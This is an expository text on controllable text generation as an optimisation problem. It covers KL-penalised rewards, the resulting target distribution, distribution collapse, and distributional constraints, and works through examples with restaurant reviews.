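# Controllable text generation as an optimisation problem

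## What is controlled text generation as an optimisation problem?

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model produce text with a chosen property, such as a positive tone, a set length or an absence of insults. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preference, the lean towards the wanted property, from utility, the capacity to produce coherent, relevant text in the right format. If the request is for a positive restaurant review, "The food was excellent and the service was wonderful" satisfies both. Replacing the adjectives with "terrible" and "disappointing" gives a coherent review with the wrong tone, while "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##" contains a word of praise but is unusable as a review.

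It is easy to make a text positive or readable if it doesn't have to be both. Printing "wonderful" forty times is positive, and an unmodified model already writes readable reviews. Control methods therefore have to be scored on each separately. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) did this for twelve systems, with one score for the share of texts that show the property and others for fluency and variety. Most systems scored worse than their original papers had reported. The scores matter little today because the systems are old (many run on GPT-2, a model from 2019), but the reason for the discrepancy remains relevant. Two classifiers can disagree about whether the same texts are positive, so Lorandi and Belz averaged the results of three.

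To turn the request into an optimisation problem, each demand needs a number, and it has to be clear what exactly one is choosing.

### A language model as a distribution over texts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 3.5%.

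The probability of a whole text y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in view:

p0(y | x) = p0(y₁ | x) · p0(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p0(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here p0 is the base model, the model before any control is applied. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Nobody could list all their probabilities, but computing any one of them takes only a hundred rounds of next-token probabilities. The model also generates text one token at a time, drawing a token, appending it and computing new probabilities for the next draw. The finished text is an exact random draw from the model's distribution over whole texts.

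Between the prompt and the logits lies a stack of layers. The weights are the numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed; GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion of them. The activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights for the particular text in front of it. One layer's basic operation is

Wh + b

where h is the vector of activations coming in, and the matrix W and the vector b (the bias) are weights. Nonlinear functions sit between these operations, as does attention, the step that carries information from one token position to another. An edit to W or b stays in the model until someone undoes it. An edit to h affects only the computation under way.

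### Reward, constraint and distance

A reward r(x, y) gives higher numbers to texts that better fit what is wanted. For the reviews, it could be a classifier's estimate of the probability that y is positive. A constraint is a requirement the text must meet, for example that the classifier's estimate is at least 0.9 or that the review names a dish. In *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, Gârbacea and Mei (2022) use "constraint" only for tests on the output and call a test on the input a condition. In translation, the source sentence is the condition, and a rule that the translation must use a certain technical term is a constraint.

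Neither the classifier nor the rule about the dish measures whether the review is readable. One could add a second reward for readability, but the common approach is to borrow readability from the base model. It already writes readable reviews, so a new distribution that stays close to it should mostly do the same. (This is a proxy, and closeness to a bad base model is worth little.) The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

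KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) ), summed over all texts y

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Two outcomes are enough to see it work. Let the base model produce a positive review half the time and a negative one half the time, and let a controlled version q produce a positive one 90% of the time. Then

KL(q ‖ p0) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

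Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the order. If q produces only positive reviews, KL(q ‖ p0) is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, but KL(p0 ‖ q) is infinite because p0 gives negative reviews some probability and q gives them none.

Control problems usually penalise KL(q ‖ p0). The penalty is finite when q drops unwanted texts, but infinite if q gives any probability to a text to which the base model gives none. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large corpus, minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the corpus to the model. A model that gave zero probability to anything in the corpus would incur an infinite loss. Aboulalaâ argues that this is why a pretrained model spreads its probability so widely, including over texts it has never seen and over false or clumsy ones. This spread is also a fair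 part of the reason pretrained models need to be controlled.

The two-outcome example treats all positive reviews as one outcome, but there are vastly many of them. The divergence is 0.69 nats if q produces only positive reviews and keeps them in the same proportions as the base model does. If q instead produces the same thirty-token positive review every time, and the base model gives each token in it a probability of one in five, the divergence rises to 30 ln 5, or about 48 nats.

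### One best text or a best distribution

That difference in computation reflects two problems that are easy to confuse. One is to find the single best text, and the other is to find the best distribution from which to draw texts.

In *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021) define the first problem as finding the text y with the highest probability under the model, subject to constraints f_i(y) ≤ ε_i. Each f_i measures how badly y misses some requirement, such as formality, and ε_i is the tolerance. Their method starts from a uniform blend of all tokens at every position and adjusts the whole sentence by gradient descent, taking repeated small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. They tested it on translation and on rewriting sentences in another style, where a user typically wants one good answer.

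Maximising probability is the wrong goal for restaurant reviews, even without constraints, because the most probable text under a language model is often bad. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) cites an earlier finding that an English-to-German translation model's most probable output was empty for 51.8% of test sentences. It also examined larger models and found other odd results, such as most probable outputs that merely repeat the prompt. For the LLaMA model, most of the prompts whose most probable output was not empty were factual questions with a single answer. This makes sense because a single right answer can hold a large share of the probability. A request for a review has countless good answers, each with a tiny share, so a blank or a stock phrase can be more probable than any of them.

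The defect lies in the model's most probable outputs. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) reports that 1,000 random samples per test sentence showed no abnormal repetition or length bias, though the most probable outputs of the same models had both problems. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence occurs only about once in 38,000 tries. Typical sequences have around ten tails. Typical human text likewise contains a fair number of mildly surprising words, and text without any is flat.

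Plain sampling also has a weakness, because it occasionally picks an implausible token. Aboulalaâ supposes that such tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token text is then almost certain to contain at least one, and everything generated after it is conditioned on that mistake.

Rewards bring back the same confusion in a less obvious form, because maximising expected reward seems to be a problem about distributions. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the optimal distribution puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, or on several if they tie. This holds even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Nobody wants a model that prints the same restaurant review for every restaurant, even if it is the best review in the world. Adding a KL penalty prevents this collapse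 because it heavily penalises repeating a single text. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation one may really care about a single output. They reply that the full distribution still carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor in these tasks too, a point the empty translations support.

In *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) extend the 2021 method from the first problem to the second. They keep the constraints and the gradient steps but add random noise at each step, so that repeated runs return different texts. In their early trials, most of the best-scoring solutions were garbled without a step that snapped the intermediate vectors back onto real tokens.

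The same choice exists for a single token. Ji and colleagues propose that a decoder, the procedure that turns probabilities into tokens, should first choose a distribution over the vocabulary and then a token from it. The decoder chooses the distribution that maximises the expected score minus a penalty on the distribution's shape. With no penalty, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, the one with score 3, which is greedy decoding. With a penalty on concentration, the result is softmax. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) restates this and lists a penalty on divergence from a reference distribution as another option.

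Choosing the best token at each step does not guarantee the best text overall. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and is followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, while token B has probability 0.4 and has one continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.06, whereas B followed by that continuation has probability 0.36.

### The general problem

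The two demands now fit in one objective, a function J that scores a distribution q over texts:

J(q) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( q ‖ p0 ), with y drawn from q

The first term is the average reward. The penalty strength β is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence from the base model. In the two-outcome example, let a positive review earn 1 and a negative one 0:

| Share of positive reviews | Average reward | KL(q ‖ p0) | J at β = 0.5 | J at β = 0.1 |
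|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (base model) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

With the higher penalty for departing from the base model, a distribution with 90% positive texts scores higher on J than one with 100%, and with the lower penalty the reverse is true. The target distribution p* is the only distribution that maximises J exactly, and it reweights the base model's texts according to their reward.

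In practice nobody gets to pick q from all possible distributions. People pick a prompt, or retrain some weights, and accept the distribution that results. Write φ for the control setting, Φ for the settings allowed, and p_φ for the distribution that setting φ produces. The problem is then:

choose φ in Φ so that J(p_φ) is as large as possible

A method's control family is the set of distributions p_φ that it can produce. J may include constraints or use a different measure of closeness from the one in the formula above. The definition of φ is just as broad. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) define a control input as any degree of freedom that a user or designer can tune, such as a prompt or a change to activations.

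### Four places to intervene

AI Steerability 360, an open-source toolkit that IBM researchers presented in March 2026 (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2026), sorts these degrees of freedom by where they act. Its p_θ, the base model with weights θ, is the same object as p0.

| Place | Notation | What φ is | For the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (input control) | p_θ(σ(x)) | σ, a rule that rewrites the prompt | Add "Write warmly" to the request |
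| Weights (structural control) | p_θ′(x) | θ′, the new weights | Train further on positive reviews |
| Activations (state control) | p_θ^h(x) | h, a hook that edits activations during the computation | Add a "positive" vector at one layer |
| Decoding (output control) | d(p_θ)(x) | d, a change to how tokens come out | Raise the odds of tokens that lead to praise |

The letter h stands for both the hook and, in Wh + b, an activation vector. IBM's documentation uses a for the hook. The toolkit also lets users combine interventions, such as an edited prompt and retrained weights, in which case φ is the whole combination.

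The notation describes where one can intervene but not which setting to use. Miehling and colleagues say that defining and finding the "best" parameters is hard, and they plan to add objective functions to help do this. Their test shows why an objective function is necessary, since text quality fell as they strengthened an intervention.

A full formalisation must specify the objective J, the allowed settings Φ, and the procedure that searches Φ. Methods can share one of these and differ in the others. For example, *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) uses the same KL-penalised reward that others optimise by retraining, but keeps the weights fixed and approximates p* by sampling. (Diffusion language models generate text by refining a whole sequence in rounds.) Two people may also both edit prompts, one by hand and one with an automatic search,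 but have opposite objectives.

Keeping the parts separate also shows where a disappointing result comes from. If a search ends at the setting φ̂, the shortfall from the target splits exactly in two:

J(p*) − J(p_φ̂) = [ J(p*) − best J in Φ ] + [ best J in Φ − J(p_φ̂) ]

The first bracket is what the method cannot produce under any allowed setting, and the second is what the search failed to find. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) make a similar split for people using generative models. They showed participants an image that a text-to-image model had produced and gave them five attempts to recreate it by prompting the same model. Because the model could produce the image, the first part was zero and any shortfall came from the search for a prompt. Annotators still rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and the fifth attempt was closer to the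 goal than the first only 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Rewrites of the first prompt made without knowledge of the goal achieved more than half of the human improvement. A smaller study with language models gave similar results.

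## What is the best distribution of texts for a given reward?

Suppose a model asked for a restaurant review can produce only four texts. The base model assigns probability 0.50 to a dull review, 0.30 and 0.15 to two decent ones, and 0.05 to an excellent one. A reward function gives them 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the average reward is 0.30 + 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.55.

A model that maximised only the average reward would write the excellent review every time, since any probability on another text lowers the average below 2. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They list tasks in which researchers saw it while training models for reward, including translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. The samples became less fluent, less varied and more repetitive.

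The usual way to maximise an average reward is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the ones that scored well. Even a learner that tried every text equally often would end up with all its probability on the top one. This collapse comes from the objective, though practitioners often blame it on poor exploration, meaning that the model settled on the first good output it found and never tried the others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reaches the same conclusion for reinforcement learning generally.

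Another problem is that several distributions can tie for the highest average reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in mathematics with an automatic checker. Every distribution that produces only correct answers has an average reward of 1, whether it keeps all of the base model's variety or always repeats a single answer, so the average reward is no basis for choosing between them.

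### Deriving the target distribution

The KL penalty gives such a reason. Written out as sums over all texts y, with the prompt x left implicit, the penalised objective is

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p0(y) )

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / [ p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

This has the form of a KL divergence from q to the quantity in square brackets, except that the bracketed values don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

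p*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Now p* is a proper distribution, and the bracket equals Z p*(y). Taking the factor Z out of the logarithm leaves

J(q) = β ln Z − β KL( q ‖ p* )

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p*, so p* is the only distribution that maximises J, and its score is β ln Z. This only requires the reward to have an upper limit, which keeps Z finite.

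A text's target probability is its base probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. A text with zero base probability stays at zero however high its reward. To become as probable as a text whose base probability is near 1, a text with a base probability of 10^−20 must have a reward about 46β higher.

Rearranged, the same identity gives the shortfall of any distribution q:

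J(p*) − J(q) = β KL( q ‖ p* )

A distribution q scores lower on J than p* does by β times its divergence from p*, whether q came from a prompt, new weights, edited activations or a decoding rule. A method that can produce only some distributions therefore maximises J by producing the one with the smallest divergence from p*.

This direction of the KL divergence penalises lost variety only lightly. Suppose q covers only half of the target's probability and keeps the right proportions within that half. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so at β = 0.01 the shortfall is 0.007 units of reward. Putting probability on texts that the target almost rules out increases the divergence far more.

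Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it sums over every possible text. It cancels, however, when one compares two texts. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on the resulting formula:

ln( p*(y₁) / p*(y₂) ) = ln( p0(y₁) / p0(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

### The four reviews

With β = 1, the calculation for the four reviews looks like this:

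| Review | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.239 |
| Decent A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.390 |
| Decent B | 0.15 | 1 | 0.408 | 0.195 |
| Excellent | 0.05 | 2 | 0.369 | 0.177 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.093 | 1 |

The target raises the expected reward from 0.55 to 0.94 and diverges from the base model by 0.20 nats. It scores J = ln 2.093 ≈ 0.74, against 0.55 for the base model. Always writing the excellent review gives a reward of 2, but its divergence from the base model is ln 20, about 3.00 nats, so it scores −1.00, much worse than the base model.

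The identity gives the same result. A distribution that always produces the excellent review has a divergence of −ln 0.177 ≈ 1.73 nats from the target, which matches the gap between 0.74 and −1.00, up to rounding.

The dull review still has a probability of 24% under the target distribution. Lowering β reduces this probability, and a constraint can forbid the review outright.

### What the penalty strength does

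Changing β moves the target along a path from the base model to the top-scoring text:

| β | Dull | Decent A | Decent B | Excellent | Expected reward | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.472 | 0.313 | 0.157 | 0.058 | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.338 | 0.169 | 0.416 | 1.34 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

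The two decent reviews stay in the ratio 2 to 1 in every row. (At β = 0.1 their probabilities are too small to show.) Their rewards are equal, so the reward term drops out of the ratio formula and the ratio depends only on the base model's probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that, in tasks with a right-or-wrong reward, no choice of β makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common correct one.

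When two texts differ in both reward and base probability, which one is more probable depends on β. The excellent review and Decent A are equally probable when the reward gap of 1 equals β ln(0.30/0.05), at β ≈ 0.56. Below that value, the excellent review is more probable.

As β grows, the target approaches the base model. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability moves onto the texts with the highest reward, and if several tie they keep their base-model proportions. For right-or-wrong rewards, the limit is what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the base model with its wrong answers removed. When β is exactly zero, however, every distribution over correct answers ties. Even a tiny penalty breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model, because it is the fully correct distribution closest to the base model.

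The effect of β depends on the base model. Dymetman calculates the β at which 90% of the target distribution's answers are correct. It is 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the base model is already right 90% of the time, β is infinite, since no change is needed. Using the same β for two base models therefore sets them different goals. Dymetman would rather specify the share of correct answers and derive β from it, which amounts to stating a constraint.

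### Collapse with the penalty on

The penalty prevents the target from collapsing completely, but it may not leave much variety. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used setting. At that setting, if two texts have equal base probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one is e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely in the target. Always producing the thirty-token review from the previous section gives a divergence of 48 nats from the base model, so the penalty would be only 0.048 units of reward. If that review scored 0.05 above the base model's average, a model that always produced it would have a higher J than the base model. A model that loses its variety in training may therefore have optimised J correctly.

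GX-Chen and colleagues respond by changing the rewards. They choose a threshold for "good enough" and, among the texts above it, take the one with the highest base probability as an anchor. Every other good text gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus that exactly offsets its lower base probability. With a threshold of 1 and β = 1, the anchor is Decent A. Decent B's reward becomes 1 + ln 2 ≈ 1.69, and the excellent review's becomes 1 + ln 6 ≈ 2.79. The new target gives each of these three reviews a probability of 0.28 and the dull one 0.17. (It also stops preferring the excellent review to the decent ones, which is the price of a threshold.)

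A model can also collapse when its target is diverse. Dymetman shows this with a language of three tokens, 0, 1 and 2, in which every text is three tokens long. A text counts as correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible texts are correct, and the base model produces one about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't check the first, but it can still produce correct texts by repeating a single token. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% to the other six correct texts.

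The handicapped model could have stayed much closer to the filtered model. But the version closest to the filtered model in the opposite KL direction, KL(p* ‖ q), is correct only about 39% of the time, and at small β the objective rewards correctness above everything else. Dymetman then removed the handicap so that the model could represent the target exactly. Gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β, this time because the search missed a better solution that was available.

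This is a toy example, and Dymetman presents its extension to real models as a qualitative prediction. Experiments on real models have had mixed results. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small language model with penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 and compared them with replay, which reuses correct solutions the model found earlier in training. On a task called PantryPlan, the largest penalty gave a higher diversity score than replay (0.93 to 0.56) and a slightly higher chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (83% to 80%). On MathIR, a maths task, that chance was only 21% with the same penalty, compared with 82% for replay.

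The base model's own diversity probably explains much of this. Its diversity score on PantryPlan was already 0.91, so staying close to it preserved useful diversity. The theoretical analysis in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly finds that the penalty preserves diversity but lowers training accuracy, and that it can hold back learning when the base model is weak.

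### From control theory to human feedback

The penalised objective predates current language models. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory that Kappen and Todorov developed in the 2000s. In KL control, an agent maximises its reward but is penalised for every departure from a default way of acting. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) applied this in *Sequence Tutor* to models that generate melodies and molecules. They trained a network on existing melodies, kept a frozen copy as the default, and trained another copy to follow rules of music theory. They used both the data and the rules because the rules couldn't capture what makes a tune beautiful, and the network trained on data alone produced tunes that wandered.

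Sequence Tutor maximised E[r]/c − KL(q ‖ p), which is J divided by β, with c in the role of β. It also tested a simpler objective that adds the frozen model's log-probability to the reward, but the optimum of that objective always produces one output. For the four reviews at β = 1, the reward plus ln p0 comes to −0.69, −0.20, −0.90 and −1.00, so the model would write Decent A every time. The KL penalty also includes −ln q(y), which is larger for outputs the model rarely produces and so spreads the probability out. Listeners rated Sequence Tutor's tunes as significantly more pleasing than those of the original network, and the molecule version produced a higher percentage of valid molecules.

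In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues used the same objective to train language models on human preferences. In this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, and the language model is then trained on its scores. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that the 2019 version adjusted β by at most 2% after each update to keep the KL divergence near a target. Practitioners later moved to a small fixed β.

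Some current recipes omit this penalty, including, according to Lambert, those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, uses β = 0 after tests in which a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward. Lambert's explanation is that automatic checkers are harder to exploit than reward models, so there is less need to stay near the base model. Without the penalty, the identity above no longer applies, and training no longer aims at p*.

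### Bayesian updating or reinforcement learning?

Everyone in the debate accepts the algebra, but they disagree about what the objective is for, particularly whether the KL penalty is part of the goal or a means of reaching it.

Korbak and colleagues think the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the base model, is part of the goal. They note that the optimal distribution, p*, has the form of Bayes' rule. It multiplies a prior, the base model, by the strength of the evidence that a text is what people want, exp(r/β), and rescales. Here β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, they treat exp(r(y)) as the probability that text y is acceptable, which requires rewards of zero or less. If r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then p* is the base model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive.

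Subtracting 2 from every reward makes the reviews satisfy this condition and leaves p* unchanged, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z. The probabilities of being acceptable are then 0.14, 0.37, 0.37 and 1. If someone draws reviews from the base model and keeps each with its probability, they keep about 28%, and those reviews follow the target distribution exactly. Maximising J over a limited set of distributions is then variational inference, a standard statistical technique for approximating a posterior (the updated distribution) that is too complicated to compute.

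Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend separating the choice of target from its approximation. For example, someone who wants a chatbot that never swears can first define the target as the base model's distribution without the texts that contain swear words, and then decide whether to retrain the model or discard bad samples. If the result disappoints, either the target was wrong or the approximation was poor, and these problems need different fixes.

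They argue against the reinforcement-learning frame on two grounds. Maximising reward without the KL term produces degenerate text, and minimising a divergence from a target works well without reinforcement learning. Their example of the second is Generative Distributional Control, which minimises KL(p* ‖ q) instead of KL(q ‖ p*) and gets comparable results. The good results therefore seem to come from the KL divergence rather than from reinforcement learning. Korbak (2024) makes the general claim in a doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, that learning from human feedback is a special case of distribution matching.

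The first half of the argument has weakened since 2022. Lambert shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter model with no KL penalty (β = 0) and calls it healthy. The reward climbs over about a million training episodes, while the divergence from the starting model rises and then fluctuates. The proof about the optimum still stands, but training stops well before the optimum. Lambert also cites evidence that models trained on their own samples tend to settle on solutions close to where they began, even with no penalty. A defender of the Bayesian reading could fairly answer that this tendency is an implicit KL penalty. But it also makes the original experiment hard to interpret, because removing the penalty from the formula doesn't remove its effect from training.

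The second half looks stronger than it did. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They trained towards the filtered model using a family of divergences that runs between the two directions of KL. At one end of the family, the models solved more theorems within 256 attempts than those from any other method in the comparison. At the other end, they did best on the first attempt. Dymetman is a co-author, and Korbak once worked with both Dymetman and Kruszewski, so this evidence is less independent than it might look. The method also updates the weights much as reinforcement learning does, replacing the reward with a score that depends on the model's own probabilities, so "without reinforcement learning" describes its objective better than its training procedure.

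Korbak and colleagues admit that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β. Halving β squares exp(r/β), which is like counting the same evidence twice, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how many times to count a reward model's score. They also admit that their account doesn't explain an experimental finding that expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula for p* partly explains this. For small departures from the base model, the target's gain in reward is about √(2 × variance of the reward × KL). This predicts a gain of 0.37 for the reviews at β = 1, and the true gain is 0.39. But training runs move much further from the base model and needn't pass through any of the target distributions.

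The best case for the reinforcement-learning reading starts with tasks that have one right answer. If the task is to find the shortest route through a maze, a model that knows the route should give it every time. Any probability on longer routes is error, so collapse onto the best answer is the desired result. If a user wants variety, such as ten different restaurant reviews, the reward can ask for it directly by scoring each review lower the more it resembles the others. Staying close to the base model is a less direct way to get variety, since the spread of text on the web has no particular connection to the spread the user wants. On this view, the KL penalty restrains training so that the model keeps exploring and its outputs stay near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable.

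Proponents of the Bayesian view can answer that no reward captures everything people want, so it makes sense to keep what the base model has learned about good text. This argument is reasonable for reviews and conversation but much less persuasive for the maze.

In many tasks with one right answer, unlike the maze, the model doesn't know the answer and has to look for it. Korbak and colleagues note that sampling several solutions to a question and taking the most common answer often beats the single most probable output. Variety also helps when a checker can pick out the successes. Suppose a varied model has a 20% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a collapsed model always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest. With one attempt per problem, the collapsed model solves more, 50% against 20%. With ten attempts, the varied model solves about 89% and the collapsed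 one still solves 50%. The effect is milder in real models. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on right-or-wrong rewards raised success on the first attempt but lowered it over many attempts, sometimes below the base model's level.

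## How are requirements written as constraints?

Suppose someone wants half of a model's restaurant reviews to name the waiter. They can state that share as a constraint, and a calculation finds the bonus to give such reviews. If they used a reward instead, they would have to choose a bonus themselves, generate a batch, count the reviews that name the waiter, and adjust the bonus until half of them did.

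Constraints on text come in three types:

| Type | Example | Requirement on the distribution q |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Every review names the waiter | f(y) = 1 for every text y that q can produce |
| Distributional | Half of the reviews name the waiter | The average of f(y) under q is 0.5 |
| Limit on an expected cost | The average harm score is at most 0.2 | The average of c(y) under q is at most 0.2 |

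Here f(y) is 1 if a review names the waiter and 0 otherwise, and c(y) is a cost, such as a classifier's harm score. A single review can break a pointwise constraint, but the other two constraints apply to the outputs taken together, so no single review can meet or break them.

Gârbacea and Mei sort constraints by content. Their categories are lexical (particular words), format (length or rhyme), semantic (topic or sentiment), syntactic (tense or pronouns) and utility (politeness, readability or factual accuracy). The same mathematics applies to all of them, as long as there is a way to assign each text a number.

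### The nearest distribution that meets the requirement

Many distributions name the waiter half the time, including one that alternates between two fixed reviews. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, choose the one nearest to the base model:

minimise KL(q ‖ p0) subject to E[ f_i(y) ] = m_i for i = 1, …, k, with y drawn from q

Each feature f_i assigns a number to every text, and m_i is the required average of those numbers. For example, every text must be about sports (m₁ = 1) and half must mention a female character (m₂ = 0.5). If the base model gave all texts equal probability, this method would be the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 for choosing the least specific distribution with given averages.

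The theorem they rely on comes from information geometry. If any distribution meets the constraints, exactly one of them is nearest to the base model, and it has the form

p*(y) = p0(y) exp( λ₁f₁(y) + … + λ_k f_k(y) ) / Z

with an extra factor of zero for any text that the constraints rule out completely. The numbers λ_i are the multipliers, and Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Take the four reviews from the previous section and suppose that the last two name the waiter. Their combined base probability is 0.20.

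| Review | Names the waiter | Base model | Half must | All must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | No | 0.50 | 0.3125 | 0 |
| Decent A | No | 0.30 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Decent B | Yes | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Excellent | Yes | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| λ | | 0 | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | infinite |
| KL from base model | | 0 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

Going from 20% to 50% raises the odds of a named waiter from 1:4 to 1:1, so exp(λ) must be 4. The relative proportions within each group don't change, just as they don't for texts with equal rewards.

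The theorem also includes what the paper calls the Pythagorean identity. For every distribution c that meets the constraints,

KL(c ‖ p0) = KL(c ‖ p*) + KL(p* ‖ p0)

KL divergence here behaves like squared length in a right-angled triangle, with KL(c ‖ p0) = KL(c ‖ p*) + KL(p* ‖ p0). The difference between KL(c ‖ p0) and KL(c ‖ p*) is the average of ln(p*(y)/p0(y)) under c. That logarithm equals Σλ_i f_i(y) − ln Z, so its average depends only on the feature averages. Because c and p* have the same feature averages, the logarithm has the same average under both, and under p* that average is KL(p* ‖ p0).

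For example, a model that writes the dull review half the time and the excellent one half the time also names the waiter in half its reviews. Its divergence from the base model is 1.15 nats, which is the sum of its divergence from p*, 0.93 nats, and the 0.22 nats that any model meeting the constraint must have. The divergence from p* is positive for every distribution except p* itself, so p* is the only minimum.

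### Requirements on every text

A pointwise constraint fits the same scheme with a required average of 1. A yes-or-no feature never exceeds 1, so it can only average 1 if every text has it. The constraint then rules out every text without the feature, and among those that remain the feature is always 1, so the exponential factor is the same for all of them and cancels. This leaves

p*(y) = p0(y) b(y) / Z

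where b(y) is 1 if y meets every pointwise constraint and 0 otherwise. This is the base model's distribution conditioned on meeting them, the same object as Dymetman's filtered model.

Here Z is the share of base-model texts that pass, and the divergence from the base model is −ln Z. For the reviews, the divergence is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. It is larger for rarer properties. Khalifa and colleagues found that the word "US" appeared in about 7 of every 1,000 texts from GPT-2 and "amusing" in about 6 of every 100,000. Requiring "US" in every text gives a divergence of about 5.0 nats, and requiring "amusing" gives about 9.7.

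### The multiplier as a reward

The solution of the constrained problem has the same form as the target distribution for a reward, p0(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. With β = 1, a reward of 1.386 for naming the waiter gives the distribution in the "half must" column. The multiplier is therefore the reward that produces the required share.

A target defined by a reward also solves a constrained problem. In the previous section, the target at β = 1 had an average reward of 0.94 and diverged from the base model by 0.20 nats. By the theorem, it is also the distribution nearest to the base model among those with an average reward of 0.94, and its multiplier is 1/β. Rewards and constraints therefore describe the same family of distributions, and the choice between them depends on whether the user wants to fix β or the average reward in advance.

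| Required share that names the waiter | λ | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.81 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 3.58 | 1.15 |
| 99% | 5.98 | 1.54 |
| 100% | infinite | 1.61 |

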